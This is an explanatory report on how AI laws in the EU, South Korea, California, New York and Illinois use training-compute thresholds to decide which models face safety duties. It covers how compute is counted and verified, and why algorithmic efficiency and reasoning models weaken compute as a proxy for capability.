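# Setting thresholds for which AI systems get intensive safety scrutiny

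## What is a scrutiny threshold, and which ones are law?

A scrutiny threshold is a rule in an AI law that determines which AI models, companies or deployments are subject to intensive scrutiny, meaning safety duties beyond an ordinary software maker's legal obligations. These duties include safety testing, published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents and outside audits. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, South Korea and three American states passed laws with such thresholds, and all five laws rely on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

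Cost is the main reason to set a threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor needs experience with people who understand the safety of advanced models, may have no financial interest in the company, and can read its safety documents unredacted. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes government guidelines under which a group independent of the development, business and marketing teams must assess the risks of the most advanced models. A ten-person firm could hardly staff such a group, and if it sells a spam filter or a tool for sorting invoices, the public would gain very little from the expense.

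California's legislature wrote this reasoning into its statute. The opening findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, call for legislation that follows the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". ("Frontier" means the most capable models of the day.) The legislature also acknowledged there that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further laws.

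### What a threshold consists of

A threshold has three parts: what the law measures, the level at which the rule starts to apply, and the duties that follow. California's law measures the computing power used to train a model and sets the level at 10^26 operations. The developer of a model above that level must publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If the developer's corporate group also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer must write, publish and follow a full safety framework as well.

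People who argue about "the threshold" are often arguing about different parts of it, so it helps to keep the parts separate. Someone who thinks 10^26 is too high may still agree with measuring computation, and a company that accepts the number may oppose the audit.

The level of a threshold strongly affects how many models and providers it covers. The EU has a lower line for general-purpose models, at 10^23 operations, and a higher one for models with what the law calls systemic risk, at 10^25. When the EU published its guidelines on the lower line in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. For the higher line, the people drafting the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers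 would face the duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since one is of models and the other of providers, but the hundredfold higher line clearly covers far fewer.

### Four things a law can measure

A *compute threshold* applies once the number of operations used to train a model passes a stated limit. A *capability trigger* applies once a model can, or may be able to, perform a specified dangerous task, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. An *entity-based trigger* depends on a company's size, revenue or research spending. A *use-based trigger* depends on a system's purpose or how many people it reaches.

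If the concern is weapons or loss of control, a capability trigger measures the danger most directly. It is also awkward to apply, because someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it. Training compute and revenue are easy to measure, but they are proxies for something harder to measure. A proxy is useful as long as it correlates with what it stands for, and much of the dispute over AI thresholds is about whether training compute still does.

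South Korea's AI Basic Act contains several of these measures. It has a compute threshold for what the ministry calls high-performance AI and a use-based track for "high-impact" AI in listed fields such as energy supply, healthcare, hiring and lending. Eichen explains that a system in a listed field generally falls outside the track if a person with proper authority really reviews the output and makes the final decision, but is more likely to fall inside if the review is a formality. The Act also requires some foreign companies with no Korean office to appoint a local representative. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists the tests for that duty: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The revenue tests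 are entity-based triggers, and the user count is a use-based one.

A law's reach depends on how it combines its measures as well as which ones it picks. The Korean rule for high-performance AI covers a model only if it reaches 10^26 operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and is likely to have wide and significant effects on people's rights or safety. Each added condition shrinks the group of models covered. When the law took effect in January 2026, the Korean government believed that no existing model met all three conditions, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

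The EU rule works more like "or", because a model can be covered through either its compute or a Commission designation. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, makes "high impact capabilities" the legal test for systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. On paper, then, the EU's trigger is capability, and the compute threshold is a quick way to apply it.

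### Operations, training and inference

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very long list of numbers called weights, which are set during *training*. The developer's computers feed data through the model, compare its output with the desired output, adjust the weights to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition of numbers with a decimal point, which computers store in a format called floating point. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number used to train a model is its *training compute*.

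The number 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. A chip running continuously at 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would take a little under four months.

FLOP in these laws is a total count of operations, like the distance a car has driven, while operations *per second* measure speed. The two are often confused. Both Eichen and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), an otherwise careful comparison of state and international rules from a Washington think tank, describe the legal unit as operations per second. That reading would make the statutes apply to fast computers, when they actually apply to models, based on the total computation used to develop them, however long it took.

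*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually much shorter than the original run, to adapt it to a task or change its behaviour. The three American statutes count the compute used for fine-tuning toward the model's total, along with compute used for reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) and other "material modifications" by the developer. Fine-tuning can also change who has the legal duties, because under EU guidelines a company that modifies somebody else's model can become its legal provider. The indicative test, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

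*Inference* is the use of a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. It also takes computation, sometimes a lot for a single hard problem. None of the five laws counts the operations a finished model performs for its users' requests.

### The comparison with accounting

Accountants have worked on a similar problem, which they call *materiality*, for much longer. A large company's accounts always contain some errors, and no auditor can chase them all. So accountants ask whether a misstatement (an error or omission, deliberate or not) is important enough to affect a reasonable investor's judgement. They can judge this by size alone, for instance as a percentage of profit (quantitative materiality), or also consider the item's nature and circumstances (qualitative materiality).

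The comparison with AI is fair because both fields have to decide when something is important enough to demand attention, both would like a number because numbers are easy to apply and predictable, and in both the people under scrutiny can see the number and plan around it. The AI statutes have also borrowed the word "material". AGORA's text of the California act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The act forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about such risks. In Illinois the auditor must describe "material deviations" from the law. None of the three state statutes defines "material", so although each uses a number to set who is covered, applying its requirements takes a good deal of judgement.

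The parallel is looser in one respect, because an accounting percentage measures the error itself, in money, while a FLOP count measures the computation that went into the model and does not directly measure what the model can do.

### The laws as they stand

Three of the five laws were in force in December 2026. The other two, in New York and Illinois, have been enacted and take effect on 1 January 2027. For New York, the table uses the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For South Korea, it follows Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by a Seoul law firm.

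| Law | Measure and level | Main duties | Status in December 2026 | Text or summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP raises a presumption; the Commission can also designate models | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; protect the model's security | In force: duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
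| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations; heavier tier above $500 million in annual revenue | All: a transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Heavier tier: published safety framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same two levels as California | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file an ownership disclosure and share the state's costs | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
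| Illinois SB 315 | Same two levels as California | Close to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (high-performance AI) | Training compute of 10^26 FLOP or more, *and* cutting-edge technology, *and* likely wide and significant impact | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life; run a risk-management system; submit the results to the science ministry | In force since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year | Shin & Kim |

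The EU row describes the upper of two tiers. Under the lower tier, providers of models that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The upper tier's 10^25 threshold is "currently under review", according to the same page. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months, and that both experts and EU governments had urged an update. The EU's use-based rules for "high-risk" systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules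 and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Penalties differ far more than threshold levels do. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). New York and Illinois cap civil penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Korea caps administrative fines at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. That won't deter a company that can afford a 10^26 training run, so compliance in Korea will have to depend on corrective orders and reputation.

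The three American laws are nearly identical by design. New York's legislature passed a different version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments she negotiated brought it into line with California's law. Illinois then copied the template and added the audit, which neither of the other two laws requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) estimates that only a few companies and models may meet the thresholds now, but that the number could grow rapidly by 2030.

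Congress could still override all three. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The American figure of 10^26 comes from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers of models above that level to report to the federal government. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois number mirrors the order's, and CSIS traces the compute thresholds in American state bills to the order. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, eight months before California enacted SB 53. The states kept the number but now use it to determine who must publish a safety framework and, in Illinois from 2028, who must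 pay for an auditor.

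## Why do laws count training compute, and how is it counted?

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a law that applies during development must rely on a quantity the developer knows in advance. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the best one available.

Laws count training compute mainly because it tracks capability. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its *loss* measures how wrong those predictions are. As developers have used more training compute, loss has fallen along a fairly regular curve, described by equations called *scaling laws*. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks too. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, and its mistakes matter more because people rely on it more.

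As training compute grows, performance on practical tasks improves less smoothly than loss does. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero at arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Such jumps are a reason to look closely at any unusually large model, since its makers may not know what it will be able to do. They also mean that a regulator can't infer from the compute figure which abilities a model has.

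Developers know early how much compute a model will need because they have to reserve thousands of chips and pay for them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate its total before it starts *pre-training*, the large first run that gives a model its general abilities. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the best time to notify between a few days and two weeks before training starts, when the developer commits its chips. Training then typically takes two to six months, so the regulator should hear of the model well before its release.

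Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could tune a model to fall short on a particular benchmark without making it much less useful, whereas training with less compute, using the same methods, produces a weaker model. A firm can still plan a training run that ends just under a limit, but it gives up some capability to do so. Outsiders can in principle check how much compute was used, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or model design.

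Finally, compute costs money, so a compute threshold mostly spares developers with small budgets. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and all work beyond pre-training. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model. This protection weakens over time, since the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

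### A first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because its links to loss, capability and risk are all imperfect. They generally advise attaching light, provisional duties to crude measures and keeping burdensome ones for better measures. In their view, a developer that passes a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They would allow a few precautions before the results are in, such as strong security around a large training run, as long as the developer can drop any that prove unnecessary.

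The Institute for Law and AI article takes the same position, and calls the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Regulators in other fields already work this way. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a thorough risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

Because compute is a crude filter, it makes sense that the EU lets providers contest its threshold. Exceeding the threshold creates a *rebuttable presumption*, a legal assumption that holds unless the provider proves otherwise. With its notification, a provider can send benchmark results or forecasts to show that its model won't match the most advanced ones. The European Commission then compares the model with the most advanced models at the time and considers how far its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Safeguards don't rebut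 the presumption, because in the Commission's view a model still has the risks that its safeguards address. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

California makes no such exception. Any foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, even if it performs poorly. But the amount of compute doesn't determine the safeguards. In AGORA's text of SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must describe the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it applies safeguards after assessing a model against them.

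### Two ways to calculate it

A developer can work out training compute from the model's design or from the machines that trained it. The design method uses a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Parameters* are essentially the model's weights. *Tokens* are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many, or four more.

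Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 in the American and Korean laws. By this formula, the model passed the EU threshold after 4.1 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the way through its training, and Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Erben and colleagues also report a longer calculation that includes the extra computation needed to process long documents. It gives 4.06 × 10^25, which is still above the EU threshold and below the American and Korean one.

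A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those active parameters go into the formula. If a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active at a time, were trained on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, its training compute would be 4.7 × 10^24 operations. It would fall below the EU line despite being more than twice the size of Meta's model.

The machine method multiplies four quantities:

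training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip achieves. For language models it is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations per second. If utilisation was 40 per cent, the cluster performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and needed around 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The same cluster would take about six months to reach 10^26.

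When a model is near a threshold, the assumed utilisation can decide which side it falls on. One of the Commission's worked examples is an image generator whose developer used 200,000 chip-hours. At an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the total is about 1.1 × 10^23, just over the EU's lower threshold for general-purpose models. At 40 per cent, it would be just under.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found an average difference of about 1.4 times. They propose requiring developers to report both results and use the geometric mean. The Commission lets the provider choose its method and accepts an estimate that the provider, in its best judgement, considers accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model whose true total was 1.04 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler think the exact method isn't critical, because the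 compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. Their reasoning holds for a model far above the threshold, but the choice of method can determine whether the law applies to a model close to it.

The EU and California also differ slightly in what they count as an operation. The EU sets its threshold in floating-point operations, and the Commission counts them all equally, whatever their numerical precision. California counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer there couldn't avoid the law by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

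### What goes into the count

Developing a model involves much more computation than one training run, so a compute threshold needs a rule for what counts toward the total. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, subject to a list of exceptions that it may change as technology evolves. California's statute addresses the question in a single sentence, which states what the total "shall include" but leaves open whether anything else counts.

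| Computation | EU guidelines (European Commission) | SB 53 (AGORA) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts if the data is private, including data later thrown away; public data does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed or exploratory experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
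| Training a separate model to score outputs | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and safety tests | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training several models that the developer then merges | Counts for all of them | Not mentioned |

Heim and Koessler would leave out all compute used after pre-training. They argue that researchers derived the scaling laws from pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent. They also argue that developers fine-tune models so often that recounting every version would be a heavy burden. The claim that fine-tuning adds little compute has weakened since they wrote. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20 per cent of the compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model with that split and 8.5 × 10^24 operations of pre-training would total about 1.06 × 10^25, which is above the EU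 threshold under the Commission's rule. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, the same model would fall below it.

Computation for reinforcement learning is awkward to count because the model has to produce attempts before anyone can reward them. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 540 times as much computation to choose a move as to learn from it. The design formula counts only the learning, while a count based on chips includes both. Erben and colleagues would include both, and the Commission's general rule supports doing so. California's statute covers "computing for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes both, though the wording isn't explicit.

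Generating *synthetic data*, which is training material produced by an AI model, can also take a lot of compute. Each token takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a developer has a 405-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth. Generating them all takes 8.1 × 10^24 operations, about four-fifths of the EU threshold. The Commission counts all of that compute if the data stays private. It counts none if the developer publishes the data, because it thinks published synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public material. Erben and colleagues recommend not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, so that the rules treat a firm that makes its own data like one that buys it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's preamble, which lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

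In *distillation*, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. The Commission excludes the compute that trained the teacher. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a total of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, even if its teacher were Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 to train. But the compute used to generate private synthetic data for the student still counts. Generating one trillion tokens with that teacher would add 8.1 × 10^23 and leave the student far below the EU threshold. Generating all 15 trillion would add 1.2 × 10^25, which would put the student above it.

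Erben and colleagues see a practical reason to exclude the compute used to train the teacher model, which is that nobody can reliably work out how much it contributes to the quality of the data. But under this exclusion, a model can have a small compute total even if it got much of its ability from the teacher, so compute may no longer track capability.

Discarded runs are less contentious. Staff may learn something from a failed experiment, but the experiment changes no parameter in the final model, so both the Commission and Erben and colleagues exclude it. California's law refers to "the original training run", in the singular, which suggests that it excludes discarded runs too.

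Two reasonable rules for counting a merged model's compute can give totals that differ tenfold. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines their weights in one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which gives 10^25, because they argue that the combination mostly draws on abilities the parts already had. They concede that a developer could hide compute by merging models this way, and would revisit the rule if that happened.

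Counting compute is harder when one company builds on another's model. California defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. That wording seems to exclude a company that only lightly adapts someone else's model, though it is not entirely clear whose computation counts toward the total. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, was more exact, according to the Institute for Law and AI article. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, while using fewer would have created a "derivative" of the old one. The EU handles the same problem with its one-third test for modified models.

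### Who checks the figure

In both the EU and California, the developer calculates its own total. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no independent technical means of verifying reported compute in the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order or Britain's voluntary system. Heim and Koessler list outside verification among compute's advantages, but regulators have largely not arranged it, though they could.

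In the EU, a provider's notification must state its estimate of training compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. It can also request technical documents, which must cover the compute, training time and energy used. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short.

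California requires less. The transparency report must give a new model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. A developer that places itself below 10^26 doesn't have to file a calculation showing this. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but would first have to find out that the developer had miscounted. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Illinois does require audits, but only of companies that already count as large frontier developers, so the audits are unlikely to catch a company that has wrongly excluded itself.

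Regulators could already do some checks. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the design and machine estimates with each other and with the electricity used, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. They also suggest looking for models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute, and protecting employees who report violations. But comparing a developer's own figures won't expose one that invents a consistent set. A modest understatement would also be hard to prove, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

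Cloud companies' records would be better evidence. Ansari rates their use as feasible today, because the companies already log chip-hours and hardware for billing. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and none cover developers that train on their own machines. The EU faces a further problem because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. Software can also help distinguish AI training from other work. One set of classifiers reached 95 per cent accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such tools against customers trying to disguise their work.

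The most direct check would be a tamper-resistant meter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but they are meant for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

California may revisit the question sooner. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It must also consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. The legislature would have to approve any change.

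## Does training compute still pick out the most capable models?

An accurate compute total helps a regulator only if the models with high totals are the most capable. That was a fair assumption when governments chose 10^25 and 10^26 as thresholds. By late 2026 it was much weaker, and some of the best evidence against it came from one of the leading developers.

### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he could draw on the company's records. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

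Anthropic's totals are low even though they include the later stages of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that they cover reinforcement learning and other post-training. The thread also quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

Kaplan gave no figures for individual models, and "most" may not include the strongest ones. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from hardware and prices, noted that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still have used more than 10^26. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series. The new guess is about a quarter of that, because it assumes half as many chips and a number format that runs about half as fast. This moves those models from three times California's threshold to somewhat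 below it. Outside estimates are one of the few ways to check a developer's own figure, but an error of that size makes them a poor check.

The disclosure matters most for the laws that use 10^26. If a Claude model is below that level by California's count, it isn't a frontier model there, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it, however capable it is. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any model above that level. Korea's rule wouldn't cover the model either, since 10^26 is one of its three necessary conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would still be well above the EU's threshold. Some Claude models might be below even the EU's threshold, but outsiders can't tell without a figure for each model.

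### Cheaper training

Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Radar Digital's news report on the post. *Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It improves when researchers find better model designs or training methods, or assemble better data.

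Researchers often describe the gain using *effective compute*, the compute that older methods would have needed for the same result. The law counts actual compute. If efficiency rises sixfold in a year, a model just under 10^26 has six times the effective compute of a model with the same total from the year before, but the law treats the two alike.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold a year. New models soon get nearly everything right on existing benchmarks, so models released a few years apart often have no useful test in common. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model that places the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale, much as an exam board compares pupils who sat different but overlapping exams. Researchers can then compare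 how much compute old and new models needed to reach the same level. The estimated gains are faster than those in earlier studies, though Ho and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent.

At sixfold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold in:

log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, fifteen months before Kaplan's post. At this rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the governor signed the law would have taken about 10^25 by the time of the post, a tenth of the compute that triggers the law.

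Anson Ho, lead author of the sixfold estimate, accepts that it is uncertain. His February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found that the error bars on published estimates ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, including post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate was between twofold and fiftyfold.

The main problem is a lack of data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. One common method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. With only a handful of models on each line, this has produced rates as implausible as 30,000-fold a year. The other method is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once, but this requires stronger assumptions. Ho assumed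 in one of his own papers that every company's methods were equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. None of the estimates fully captures gains from post-training, and developers who tune their models to do well on benchmarks make progress look faster than it is.

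Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researchers know exactly how much compute they used. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of them. With 10^19 operations per model, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But the study tested only public methods and only pre-training, and its largest runs used a ten-millionth as much compute as a 10^26-operation run.

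Some improvements work better in larger training runs. Ho describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Small experiments may therefore understate the gains at the frontier, and a rate of improvement measured on large models may not hold as developers try to reach the same capability with ever smaller runs.

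The table applies the different rates to a model that needs 10^26 operations today.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small-scale pre-training | 1.9-fold | 44 months | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI review, low end | 2-fold | 40 months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
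| Epoch AI review, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months | 10^23 |
| Epoch AI review, high end | 50-fold | 7 months | 8 × 10^20 |

The last row is hard to believe, since it holds only if gains at the frontier carry over to runs a hundred thousand times smaller. But even at the slowest rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in under four years. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models, though it is unclear how quickly that number will grow.

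Meanwhile, the number of models above a fixed threshold grows because developers keep buying more and better chips. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from its own projections, and expects regulators either to cope with a large number of models or to raise their thresholds over time. A fixed threshold can therefore cover large models that are no longer remarkable and miss small ones that match the leading models of a year or two earlier.

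### Reinforcement learning and inference

Until about 2024, developers improved language models mostly by making pre-training larger. Then they began to use much more reinforcement learning, especially to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early examples.

The law counts reinforcement learning, but an operation used for it can add more capability than one used for pretraining. Radar Digital reports a comparison from Kaplan's post that shows how much can change after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, which Kaplan and others have discussed as an alternative to compute. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The index scores came from tests run under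 different settings, so small gaps may mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is larger than the 10-point gain across the three Sonnet models.

GPT-5 is a more direct counterexample to the compute proxy. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's research. Another study on the list found that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer had been.

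Progress also sped up at about the time developers made this change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's combined benchmark index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The timing fits the rise of reasoning models but doesn't prove that they caused the speedup.

The EU's threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) doubted that this wording could cover what makes reasoning models capable unless regulators stretched it "quite far". The European Commission's rule on reinforcement learning has since resolved part of this legal problem, but it doesn't address inference compute, which reasoning models also depend on.

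A user can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses more computation when answering. Ansari doesn't report a measurement of this. If it is even roughly right, a model could be far below every upper-tier threshold and still perform like one above them.

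Adding inference to the training total wouldn't solve this. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and writes 100,000 tokens each time. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^19 operations. That is twice the compute of Patel and Han's largest training runs and might turn a failure into a success, but it is only one five-millionth of 10^26. Adding up all users' requests would give a much larger total, but it would mostly measure the model's popularity. The compute a user can use on a single task is a more relevant measure, but it isn't a fixed property of the model and can change long after the developer has filed its compute estimate.

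Software built around a model can have a similar effect. Developers turn models into *agents* by giving them tools, memory and a program that keeps them working towards a goal. Ansari notes that some of an agent's capability comes from this software. Training compute doesn't measure that added capability, so a regulator that relies on training compute alone will treat a chatbot and a highly capable agent as the same model if they have the same weights.

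### Distillation

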